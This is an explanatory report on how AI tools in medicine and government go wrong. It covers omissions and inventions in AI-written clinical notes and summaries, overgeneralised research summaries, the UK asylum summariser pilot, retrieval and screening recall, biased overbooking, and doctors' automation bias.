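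Retracted trials show how far bad evidence can spread once it gets into a review. According to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, a 2025 study, VITALITY, traced 1,330 retracted trials into 847 systematic reviews. The trials changed the direction of the combined result in 8.4% of the affected analyses and its statistical significance in 16.0%. Evidence from 68 distorted reviews reached 157 guideline documents, and only 5% of reviews were corrected after a retraction. Retracted trials are in one respect more dangerous than fabricated references, because they are published articles with numbers a reviewer can copy.

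Researchers could trace fabricated references in the same way, by searching reviews and guidelines for the 4,046 that Topaz's team has already identified and for the 2,810 papers that cite them. For each match, the guideline's committee could remove the fabricated evidence and decide whether it would still make the same recommendation.

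## What summaries and AI-written notes leave out or change

A reader can look up a doubtful reference, but can't tell from a summary alone what it has left out. Summaries are also harder for researchers to audit, because no database lists what a good summary of a particular patient's file would contain. Someone who understands the case has to read the file and judge. Studies of summaries are therefore much smaller than audits of references, and their results depend more on who did the judging.

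### How true sentences can mislead

Suppose a patient's record contains these three invented entries:

> 3 February. Back pain. Ibuprofen gave good relief, but her kidney function fell sharply and recovered only after she stopped taking it.
>
> 10 March. Back pain again. Paracetamol had little effect.
>
> 2 June. Blood pressure normal on amlodipine. Her sister has just started insulin for diabetes.

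An AI tool turns them into this summary:

> Recurrent back pain. Ibuprofen gave good relief in February, paracetamol had little effect in March. Blood pressure normal on amlodipine.

Everything in the summary is true, but it omits the clause about ibuprofen affecting the patient's kidneys. When her back hurts again in August, six months after that happened, a doctor who has read only the summary will probably prescribe ibuprofen, which a doctor who had read the record would not do.

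The tool could also have kept the clause but placed it at the end of a long list of old complaints, where a hurried doctor would miss it. Other changes make the summary false, though close to something in the source. If a doctor writes "possible heart failure, scan requested" and the tool keeps only "heart failure", the summary presents a suspicion as a diagnosis. A tool can also mix up people or dates, for example by recording a sister's diabetes as the patient's. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of mix-up in AI-drafted notes. One draft listed a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's, and another confused a medicine stopped years before with one stopped the previous day.

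Some errors in AI-written notes are too strange to do much harm, but plausible ones are more worrying. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a note-writing tool in a cardiology clinic that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care. The same tool once added "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient talked about their history of cancer. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a tool that used both video and sound listed an allergy to prawns as no known allergies, which a reader would have no reason to doubt.

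### Notes drafted from consultations

Ambient scribes record a consultation and draft the doctor's note. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis used one to draft 7,545 notes, and graded 356 of the drafts for a study by Taylor and colleagues. They looked for omissions, invented content, bias, and real remarks that the tool had wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person. They rated each problem from 0 to 5 by the harm it could cause if left uncorrected.

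About a third of the drafts had at least one problem. Omissions were the most common (18% of drafts), followed by inventions (11.5%). In 5.3% of drafts, the doctor rated a problem as a serious or imminent risk of harm. One such draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another left out the weight loss and fatigue the patient had mentioned. If the graded drafts were typical, the tool produced about 400 drafts with a serious error in two months.

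The doctors rated 22% of the invented statements as serious, but only 11% of the omissions. They may have missed some omissions, though. Biro (2025) points out in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* that a doctor can recognise a wrong statement on the page, but has to remember the consultation to notice that something is missing. Half of the gradings at Davis took place more than 3.9 hours after the visit.

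Biro's own test reduced this problem by having researchers and junior doctors act out scripts of 11 real consultations while two commercial scribes listened. The junior doctors then found 127 errors in 31 of the 44 draft notes, and 69% of the errors were omissions. One note on an ear examination left out which ear was examined. The study did not grade the errors by potential harm.

Ontario's purchasing agency tested a larger set of products when choosing AI scribes for the province's health services. It sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed the assessors' comments on the 20 approved products. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine invented something, such as a referral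 for therapy or a finding of "no masses". Seventeen missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one recording.

These products won approval partly because accuracy counted for only 4% of the score, while a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. A bidder could have scored zero for accuracy and still passed.

Two recordings are too few to estimate how often each product errs. Since every vendor used the same recordings, one hard-to-hear drug name could have caused all twelve drug errors. On the other hand, nobody observed the vendors producing their notes, so they could have run the recordings several times before choosing what to submit. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, adds that the findings apply to tools in use up to summer 2025.

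Error rates look much lower when researchers count sentences rather than notes. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes and found that 1.47% were inventions. But if each note has 20 sentences and the inventions occur independently, about 26% of notes will contain at least one. Asgari and colleagues also found an omission rate of 3.45%, more than twice the rate of inventions.

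### Whether people write better notes

The US Veterans Health Administration compared 11 AI scribes with 18 clinicians. Both groups wrote notes from recordings of five simulated primary-care visits, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The clinicians' notes scored higher for all five visits, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) reports a gap of up to 23 points on a 50-point scale. Some recordings were deliberately difficult, with accented speech in two visits, background noise in one and masks in another, according to NEJM Clinician.

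This comparison probably overstates how well clinicians do in practice, because they did not write their notes under real-world conditions, as the researchers acknowledge in an account reposted by Awesome Capital (2026). *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared AI notes with human notes from ordinary outpatient practice, and the AI notes scored slightly higher, averaging 37.1 out of 40 against 34.6. They were more thorough and better organised, but slightly less accurate. That study had only 18 pairs of notes, so neither result is conclusive. Together they suggest that an AI scribe writes worse notes than a clinician who has time to write, but does about as well as a busy one.

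### Summaries of hospital records

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary, which the family doctor may rely on for months. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared versions of the main narrative written by doctors and by AI for 100 hospital stays in San Francisco. Twenty-two doctors reviewed them without knowing which were which. They rated the overall quality about the same, but found an average of 2.91 errors per AI summary and 1.82 per doctor's summary. The average potential for harm per error was almost identical, but the AI summaries got a worse overall harm score because they contained more errors. Both scores were below 1 on a scale from 0 to 7.

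The program made 60% more errors here than people did, though people also summarise badly, as defenders of the task-based view point out. Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 write up 256 poisoning cases from earlier notes, and compared the results with what senior doctors had written.

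| Average per record | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.45 | 1.62 | 0.68 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Inventions | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The models invented things no more often than the doctors did, but left out more than twice as much. Five of GPT-5.1's records, eight of DeepSeek's and two of the doctors' could have caused permanent harm or worse. Zhu and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.02), but a standard chi-squared test on their counts gives a p-value of about 0.16, so it could easily be chance. Some of their other test results also don't match their averages, which is a reason to treat the study with caution.

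How much a tool leaves out depends partly on how much it writes. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital. The AI versions averaged 124 words and the doctors' 204. Eight clinicians rated the AI versions as equally correct but less complete. Twenty AI summaries (6.8%) scored two or less out of five for completeness. Half of those 20 were missing the course of the illness, nearly half the plan for further care, and a quarter the medication.

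The clinicians noticed no invented details, but they did not have the full patient records, so they could have missed a plausible invention or a fact left out of both versions. The study may therefore have undercounted both kinds of error. A family doctor who receives the summary is in a similar position.

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-written and doctor-written summaries of hospital stays at New York University's hospitals. The AI summaries were longer (282 words against 226) and more complete. Junior doctors had ten minutes to read a patient's record and three minutes to edit each version, and senior doctors then compared the edited versions. The senior doctors found fewer false statements in the version originally written by a doctor in 26% of comparisons, and fewer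 in the AI version in 9.5%. The rest were even, and most of the differences were slight.

In many of the New York errors, the tool put events in the wrong order. Its older models could not read a whole record at once, so it summarised each note, combined the results into daily summaries and summarised again. Small and colleagues note that newer models can take in more text and no longer need these steps. A hospital that uses a newer model might see fewer of these errors, but it would still have to decide how long a summary should be.

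Stanford tried a more recent system, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 11 hospital doctors over ten weeks. *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* (TechTarget) reports that its summaries had a low potential for harm. *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (epocrates, 2026) reports that the doctors used the system's text for 57% of 384 discharges and that missing details were still the main concern. The detailed safety feedback covered only 100 summaries, so it could easily have missed rare but dangerous errors.

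### How many of the errors matter

Most of these studies measure either e, the error rate in the formula for wrong decisions, or the number of errors per document. Far fewer provide any evidence on p, the share of errors that are pivotal. Those that do at best grade errors by potential harm, and their results vary greatly with the definition used.

| Errors graded | What counted as serious | Share that were serious |
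|---|---|---|
| Inventions in AI notes (Asgari and colleagues) | Could affect diagnosis or management | 44% |
| Draft notes with any problem (Taylor and colleagues) | Serious or imminent risk of harm | 17% |
| Errors in AI discharge summaries (San Francisco study) | Potential for permanent harm or worse | 2% |
| Errors in doctors' discharge summaries (San Francisco study) | Potential for permanent harm or worse | 3% |

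These clinical studies didn't test whether doctors chose a different treatment when the summary was faulty, so none of these percentages is p. Leaving out a scan that the hospital has already booked sounds dangerous but may change nothing. Leaving out that the patient prefers tablets to injections may change what the doctor prescribes without harming anyone.

Even so, the grades suggest that the hypothetical hospital summariser's figure of 300 pivotal errors in 200,000 uses was too low. At the rate Taylor and colleagues found, more than 10,000 of 200,000 drafts would contain a serious error. In San Francisco, only one of the 100 AI summaries had an overall score that indicated potential for permanent harm. That rate would mean 2,000 in 200,000, though a single case is weak evidence. Both figures are for drafts and summaries that nobody had yet checked.

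### Research summaries that claim too much

A summary of a scientific paper can overgeneralise. If a trial found a drug safe in patients under 60, for example, the summary might call the drug safe without mentioning the age limit. A committee that reads only the summary might then recommend the drug to an 80-year-old woman.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for such overgeneralisations in 4,900 summaries of abstracts and articles, written by ten language models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. The rate of inaccurate conclusions reached 73%, according to Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*. Some chatbots' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to overgeneralise, according to Scimex's *AI summaries of scientific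 research oversimplify findings*.

Models told to be accurate were about twice as likely to overgeneralise as models asked for a simple summary, according to Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*. A careful user who asks for accuracy may therefore get a less faithful summary and trust it more. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest testing models for overgeneralisation and lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

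They also found that newer models tended to do worse than older ones. All of the models they tested now have successors, but no one seems to have repeated the test on current models, so it is unclear whether the trend has continued. A follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025), instead examined how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret sentences such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", which do not say how many people they apply to.

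An overgeneralised summary doesn't always change a decision. A committee that reads the original paper will see who took part in the trial, and a broad conclusion is sometimes correct even if the trial alone doesn't support it. High error rates matter most to someone who reads dozens of summaries to choose which few papers to open.

### The asylum summaries

The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) came closer than the clinical studies to checking how AI summaries affect decisions. Home Office officials decide whether people can stay in Britain as refugees, partly from interview transcripts that can exceed 50 pages. In two pilots between May and October 2024, a test group of officials received AI summaries of the transcripts, while a comparison group worked without them.

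Officials with summaries reviewed the transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average. They were not meant to decide from the summary alone. But the designers had left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot simple, so an official who doubted a statement had to search the transcript for it. Some said they saved little time as a result, and 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries.

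Technical specialists checked each summary before any official saw it. They judged 9% inaccurate or missing information, and removed them. Officials then handled those cases as usual.

The Home Office also had reviewers assess the quality of a sample of decisions from both groups. They upheld a similar proportion in each, and none of their reasons for faulting a decision concerned the tool. The evaluation concludes that the tool did not affect decision quality. However, it doesn't give the sample size, and the two groups handled different cases, so the reviewers could have missed a small effect.

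Removing the faulty summaries was right for the applicants, but it also removed the evidence that would have mattered most. The pilot could only compare decisions made with summaries that had passed a check against decisions made without any. This comparison helps show whether a good summary distorts a decision, but it gives almost no information about p for the other 9%, because no official decided a case with one of those summaries.

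In November 2025 the Home Office minister Alex Norris told Parliament that a full roll-out would follow in the new year, according to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2025). A 2026 answer on Parallel Parliament repeated the 9% figure and said the summariser was not yet in operational use. Lawyers have questioned whether the summariser is only an aid. A legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration-law information service, points out that the summariser and a related search tool "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" rather than just indexing the evidence.

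If the error rate stayed at 9%, 10,000 cases would produce 900 faulty summaries. The Home Office could keep these from reaching officials by having specialists check every summary, as it did in the pilot, but the checks would use up some of the 23 minutes saved on each case.

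## What search, screening and scheduling tools keep out of sight

A list of search results can mislead a committee by leaving out articles, even if every article on it is real, relevant and correctly described. A reader who doubts a summary can check it against the file, but has no similar way to check a list of search results, because the missing articles could be anywhere in the literature. Programs that screen articles for a review, or decide which patient gets which appointment, can cause the same kind of error.

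### How a search tool ranks documents

Older search programs look for the user's words. Many newer ones use a dense retriever, a language model that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program multiplies the query's numbers (q) by the document's numbers (d), adds up the results and shows the documents with the highest scores first:

score = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

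If each list had only two numbers, one for the topic and one for how smoothly the text reads, then for a query of (3, 1), a clumsily written trial report at (3, 0) would score 9. A polished article at (2.8, 2) would score 10.4 and rank higher, even though it fits the topic slightly less well. Real lists have hundreds of numbers with no such labels, which makes this kind of preference hard to notice.

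Bias can also enter before the ranking. A tool can't rank a document that isn't in its collection, so a search of mostly English articles can miss a trial published only in Japanese. Chatbots that produce references from their training data have a similar limit, because that data comes mainly from free-to-read text. About 90% of the real references that Naser got from two small GPT-5 models were open-access, compared with 50–55% of the published literature.

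### A preference for AI-written text

Some retrievers rank AI-written text above human-written text with the same meaning. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections that contained both versions of each passage. The five retrievers trained mainly on examples of questions and relevant passages favoured the AI versions in every collection, though some of the differences could be due to chance. In a collection of Covid-19 research, AI versions took between 57% and 67% of the top five places, weighted by rank.

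The other eight retrievers were less predictable. One general-purpose model, GTE, leaned towards AI text in 13 of the 14 collections, while another, BCE, leaned towards human text in 12. A hospital therefore can't assume that a search tool it buys either has or lacks this bias.

Training seems to cause the bias toward AI-written text. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) tested a retriever called Contriever on 300 scientific claims. Initially, it ranked the relevant human-written text first for 27.7% of the claims and the AI rewrite first for 22.7%. After further training on MS MARCO, a standard collection of search questions with relevant passages marked, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%.

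Huang and colleagues think retrievers learn this bias from MS MARCO, where the passages marked as relevant tend to be more fluent and slightly more specific than the rest. AI-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways, so a retriever can learn to treat their style as a sign of relevance. Fluency alone explains very little, since its correlation with the retrievers' scores was only about 0.02 to 0.03, and Xion and Nejdl's own test of that explanation came out close to chance. But Huang and colleagues reduced the bias by training on relevant and irrelevant passages with a similar style, and also by removing the style-related part of each list of numbers at search time, which fits their account.

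A search tool's preference for AI-written versions does no harm when those versions are accurate. But if a chatbot's summary of a trial ranks above the trial itself, a reader who relies on the summary misses whatever it left out. If both appear in the results, the reader may mistake them for two independent sources.

### Famous papers and famous authors

Chatbots also tend to recommend work that is already well known. The median real reference in Naser's experiment had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, while the typical paper in those fields had 50 to 100. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which models also favoured prestigious journals and papers with shorter titles.

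Zhao and colleagues looked for the same tendency in published papers. Real researchers named in fabricated references had on average 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references. The team then examined the valid references in the same papers, reasoning that a chatbot had probably suggested some of those too. The researchers cited in these references also tended to be more productive and more cited than those cited in similar papers without fabrications.

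Zhao and colleagues call this evidence "suggestive". They matched the papers by date, field and number of references, but not by author experience, which is another plausible explanation. Authors who cite fabricated works have usually published much less than their peers, and a newcomer to a field may cite its famous names without a chatbot's help.

An earlier study by several of the same researchers, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), points the other way. It compared scientists' citations before and after they apparently began writing with AI. Relative to scientists who had not adopted AI, adopters cited work that was about four and a half months newer and had 2.3% less citation impact. After Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing in 2023, readers who reached arXiv through Bing also moved towards newer and less-cited papers, compared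 with readers who came from Google.

These findings may be compatible, because Bing's chatbot searched the web, while a model that answers without searching is likely to reproduce what appeared most often in its training data. Scientists who use AI to polish their writing may also find their references without it. There is therefore good evidence that chatbots favour famous work when they suggest references without searching, but not that every AI tool scientists use does so.

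The evidence on the age of cited papers is just as mixed. The experiments summarised in *Who Gets Cited?* found that models favour recent work, whereas *Citing Less Critically* (2026) found that models cite older papers than people do. In five of the six models tested, the gap was widest for citations meant to contrast with the author's claim, and for four of these models, those papers were on average 1.6 to 3.1 years older than the ones people chose. If that holds generally, models are weakest at finding recent evidence against a claim, which is what a drug safety committee most needs.

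### Six chatbots against PubMed

In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, 2026), thirteen medical librarians asked six AI chat tools for articles on two topics. One was teach-back, in which patients repeat their instructions in their own words before leaving hospital, and the other was low-bacteria diets for people at risk of infection. After each request, the librarians asked for "additional" articles up to three times. For comparison, they also searched PubMed, the free database of medical articles, once per topic, using a simple search of the kind a non-expert might try.

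PubMed returned 134 articles, of which 41 were relevant. Every one of the six AI tools missed the same 31 of those 41. Claude found 43 relevant articles, including 21 that neither PubMed nor any other tool found. Perplexity found 42 and shared the most articles with the other tools, but it took 44 prompts, compared with two searches for PubMed.

PubMed and Claude found at most ten of the same relevant articles, so together they found at least 74, and each missed at least 40% of the known relevant articles. We can also roughly estimate the total, including articles both missed. PubMed found at most 10 of Claude's 43 articles, or 23%. If it found the same share of all relevant articles, there would be at least 176. This assumes the two searches are independent, which they probably aren't, because the librarians also counted items such as dissertations and web pages that PubMed may not hold.

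The AI tools' results looked more complete than they were. Most tools gave four or five references per answer, however large the literature on the topic, and repeated themselves when asked for more. Ettien and colleagues point out that a user might conclude that nothing else exists. Results also varied between users. A given user had an 87% chance of seeing a given real article from OpenEvidence's results but only a 21% chance with ChatGPT's, so two committee members could ask ChatGPT the same question and read almost entirely different articles.

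The librarians collected these results in August and September 2024, and all the tools have changed a great deal since, so the study is more useful for learning how to test a search tool than for choosing one now. The librarians expect that an expert's PubMed search would have found many of the articles that only the AI tools returned.

### What screening throws away

A systematic review starts with a broad search that may return thousands of records. Reviewers read the titles and abstracts, discard what looks irrelevant and read the rest in full. Nobody normally looks again at the discarded records, so a good screener needs high recall:

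recall = eligible studies kept ÷ all eligible studies

If 50 studies are eligible and the screener keeps 40 of them, its recall is 80%. A screener could reach 100% by keeping every record, so recall means little unless we also know how many records it discarded.

Recent tests give very different figures. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* compared a system called otto-SR with graduate-level researchers on 32,357 records from five published reviews. *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* (Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a review of stem-cell treatment after heart attacks. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) tested human and LLM screening on studies of what people's gaze means to others.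 *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* (2026) tested two models run on the reviewers' own computers.

| Subject of the review | Screener | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Five published reviews | otto-SR | 96.7% |
| Five published reviews | Researchers | 81.7% |
| Stem cells after heart attacks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98–100% |
| Stem cells after heart attacks | GPT-5 | 95–99% |
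| The meaning of gaze | GPT-5.4, records in several files | 82–83% |
| The meaning of gaze | One expert, or a team of four assistants | 82–83% |
| Emergency department crowding | LLaMA 4 Scout | 80% |
| Emergency department crowding | LLaMA 3.3 | 67.5% |

The subject probably explains part of the difference. An abstract usually makes clear whether a study is a randomised trial of stem cells, but not always whether it is about the social meaning of gaze. The models may also have seen the stem-cell review during training, as Fagerberg and colleagues acknowledge.

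Screening results also depend on how many abstracts the model receives at once. GPT-5 mini found 88% of the relevant stem-cell articles when given 200 abstracts at a time, but only 48% when given 400. It still returned a correctly formatted table with a decision on every abstract, so the user would have had no warning that it had missed about half of the relevant articles.

Two screeners with the same recall can also lose different studies. Figalová and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 twice with the same instructions on 1,131 records. The two runs had nearly identical recall but gave different decisions on 94 records, including 29 eligible ones that only one run kept. Combining the records kept by either run would have retained about 275 of the 316 known eligible studies, or 87%, compared with about 261 from a single run. Both runs missed the other 41 or so.

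Even these figures may be too high, because reviewers count a study as eligible only after reading it in full. In the gaze review, nobody read in full the 209 records that the screening ruled out, and the team could not obtain another 63. If 20 of those unread records were eligible and a screener had rejected all of them, the screener's recall would fall from 83% to 78%.

Reviewers can estimate how many relevant records a screening tool missed by re-reading a random sample of the records it excluded. For *Continuous glucose monitoring for diabetes prevention in adults with prediabetes* (2026), two people re-read 100 of the 339 records that an AI tool had excluded and found two that it should have kept. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from 0.2% to 7.0%, so the tool could have wrongly excluded as many as 24 of the 339. The human re-screening also rejected one of the two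 at first, and the reviewers corrected this only when they looked again.

People's omissions are just as invisible, and AI can help find them. When otto-SR repeated and updated 12 reviews from Cochrane, a leading publisher of systematic reviews, it found 114 eligible studies, while the original reviews had 64. Some of the extra studies may be newer than the reviews. After people checked the results, two reviews gained a statistically significant finding and a third lost one.

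### Which missing studies matter

A missing study often makes no difference to a review's results. Kusa, Zuccon and colleagues (2023), in *Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation*, deleted publications at random from published reviews and recalculated the results. Removing one publication from each review left 95% of the results the same, and removing five left 76% the same, although search tools don't miss studies at random.

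Suppose ten equally large trials have tested a drug. Eight found an effect of 0.30 and two found none, so the average is (8 × 0.30 + 2 × 0) ÷ 10 = 0.24. If a committee's search tool finds only the eight successful trials, the average rises to 0.30, a quarter higher, even though every trial on the list is real and the committee has reported each one correctly.

The tool's recall is 80%, which would also be true if it had missed any other two trials:

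| The two missing trials | Average of the other eight | Chance if the tool misses two at random |
|---|---|---|
| Both found no effect | 0.300 | 1 in 45 |
| One found no effect | 0.263 | 16 in 45 |
| Both found an effect | 0.225 | 28 in 45 |

If the committee recommends the drug only when the effect is at least 0.28, random misses would lead to a wrong recommendation one time in 45, but a tool that always misses the unsuccessful trials would lead to one every time. The committee would also be overconfident, because the eight remaining trials agree perfectly.

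Trials that find nothing are less likely to reach a journal and attract citations, so there is good reason to expect AI search tools to miss them more often. *Use of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Platforms to Support Searches in Evidence Synthesis Studies* (Sousa‐Pinto, Bognanni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three AI search platforms could find the trials in a review that had informed allergy guidelines. The review covered 32 trials of mometasone, a drug for hay fever and similar allergies. In November 2024, the platforms together found 18 of the 21 trials published as full papers with a DOI, but none of the other 11, nine of which existed only as results in a trial registry. One platform, Elicit, found all 18 by itself.

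Using only the trials that the AI platforms found had a small effect on the results. All four pooled estimates moved towards a larger benefit, for example from 0.95 to 0.98 points on a scale of nasal symptoms and from 0.38 to 0.46 on a quality-of-life scale, but the changes were well within the margins of error. The effect on how certain the evidence seemed was more worrying. The full review had rated its certainty for one outcome as moderate because the trials' results differed. With only the trials that the platforms found, the rating would have risen to high.

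The first screening for the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) used a fixed set of rules and missed three eligible studies. A second procedure recovered them, and two are among the more consequential studies in the review.

### Accurate predictions, longer waits

A scheduling tool selects among patients, because giving one patient a good appointment leaves a worse one for another. Doctors sit idle when patients don't turn up, so some clinics book two people into the same slot. *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* describes a version called predictive overbooking. A machine-learning model predicts how likely each patient is to turn up, and a second program uses the predictions to arrange the day, trying to minimise a weighted total of the patients' waiting time and the doctor's idle time and overtime.

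If a clinic has four patients and three 20-minute slots, two people must share the last slot. Suppose Anna and Ben each have a 90% chance of turning up, and Carl and Dina each have a 60% chance. If Anna and Ben share the slot, both will come 81% of the time and one will have to wait 20 minutes, for an average of 16.2 minutes of waiting. If Carl and Dina share it, the average is only 7.2 minutes. The scheduling program therefore puts Carl and Dina together, so only they risk having to wait.

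In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021) studied a large specialty clinic whose Black patients were more likely to miss appointments. State-of-the-art scheduling made Black patients wait about 30% longer than other patients. The data covered about 40,000 appointments, according to Healthcare IT News' *Study*, and removing socioeconomic information did not eliminate the gap. Other information in the data probably also distinguished the two groups.

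The researchers removed the racial gap in waiting times by having the program minimise the waiting time of whichever racial group was expected to wait longest, instead of the waiting time of all patients. The new schedules cost about as much as the old ones. Methods that ignored race were not both fair and efficient.

In the four-patient clinic, a fairer schedule might have Anna share a slot with Carl. The average wait would rise from 7.2 minutes, when Carl and Dina share, to 10.8 minutes, but the waiting would no longer fall on one group. A real clinic has many more patients to rearrange, which may be why Samorani and colleagues could remove the gap with so little loss of efficiency.

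A test of the prediction model alone would not have found this problem, because the model was right that some patients were less likely to come. But the patients who wait are the ones who did come, and some of them wait longer because of how other patients behaved. This weakens the argument that the worse slots should go to people who often miss appointments.

### How a delay becomes a harm

Samorani and colleagues measured waiting times but not health, and a few extra minutes in a waiting room are usually an inconvenience. The wait could become a medical problem if a patient has to leave for work before seeing the doctor, or decides not to come next time. The missed visit would then lower the patient's predicted chance of attending, making the program more likely to assign another bad slot.

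A delay of weeks can do harm more directly, because the disease gets worse while the patient waits. Suppose a referral tool wrongly files 1,000 chest-pain referrals as routine, and each patient sees a cardiologist six weeks late. If each week of delay causes heart attacks in 0.5% of these patients, the tool's errors cause 30 heart attacks. Wrongly marking referrals as urgent can also do harm because it pushes other patients back, as in the simulated clinic where referrals fed back into scheduling. Those patients may be harmed even if the tool handled their own referrals correctly.

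The medical records would not reveal the cause, because each would show only a referral, a routine appointment and a heart attack before the appointment date. To find the error, the hospital would have to give a cardiologist a random sample of the referrals marked as routine and ask how many should have been urgent.

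## Whether the people who rely on these tools catch their errors

Health services and regulators count on the doctor or official who reads an AI-written summary to notice its mistakes. The 40% miss rate for the hypothetical hospital was an assumption, and the roughly 80% rate for fabricated references came from moderators and journals, not from people using a tool's output at work. Several experiments have measured how professionals respond to faulty AI output. In the one most like everyday office work, doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts.

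### Why careful people miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, researchers first described it in aviation and later in software that advises doctors. People with this bias may go along with the machine even when they have contradictory evidence in front of them. The review describes it as plausible that chatbots strengthen the bias, because fluent text can sound more certain than it should, but none of the studies it covers tested this directly.

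Even a sceptical reader who has only the summary cannot see what it left out. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to check independently, so omissions may get the least scrutiny.

Checking also takes time. *For the record*, a review of AI note-writing tools, covers simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes research that compared AI-drafted replies to patients with doctors' real ones. The researchers concluded that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than writing the reply themselves.

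A busy doctor who checks summaries carefully will also rarely find a pivotal error. At the hypothetical hospital's rates (3% × 5%), about one summary in 667 contains one. Even if a proper check took only four minutes, finding one would take about 44 hours. If the vendor halved the error rate, it would take about 89 hours. Doctors may therefore check less as a tool improves. If they do, the miss rate would rise, and wrong decisions would fall by less than the error rate does.

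Employers can discourage checking too. *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures* (Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which human overseers intervened correctly only about half the time, mainly because they put their organisation's goals first.

When several people handle a document, each may assume that another has checked it. A doctor may expect the pharmacist to catch a dangerous prescription, while the pharmacist expects the doctor to have compared the summary with the patient's file. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have studied it since the 1960s in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency.

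### Doctors with faulty drafts and faulty advice

Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. At least 13 doctors missed each one, and only one doctor corrected all four. Even so, 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy. The study had no group that wrote replies without AI, so the doctors' own replies might have contained errors too.

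In the comparison of hospital summaries at New York University, junior doctors changed a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of the doctor-written ones, even though senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI versions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*.

Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis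 was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the doctors who received faulty advice were right only about 62% of the time on the other three. They were free to ignore the advice, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. But the comparison group received good advice, so the trial shows how much worse doctors do with faulty advice than with good advice. Doctors with no advice might also have scored below 90.5%.

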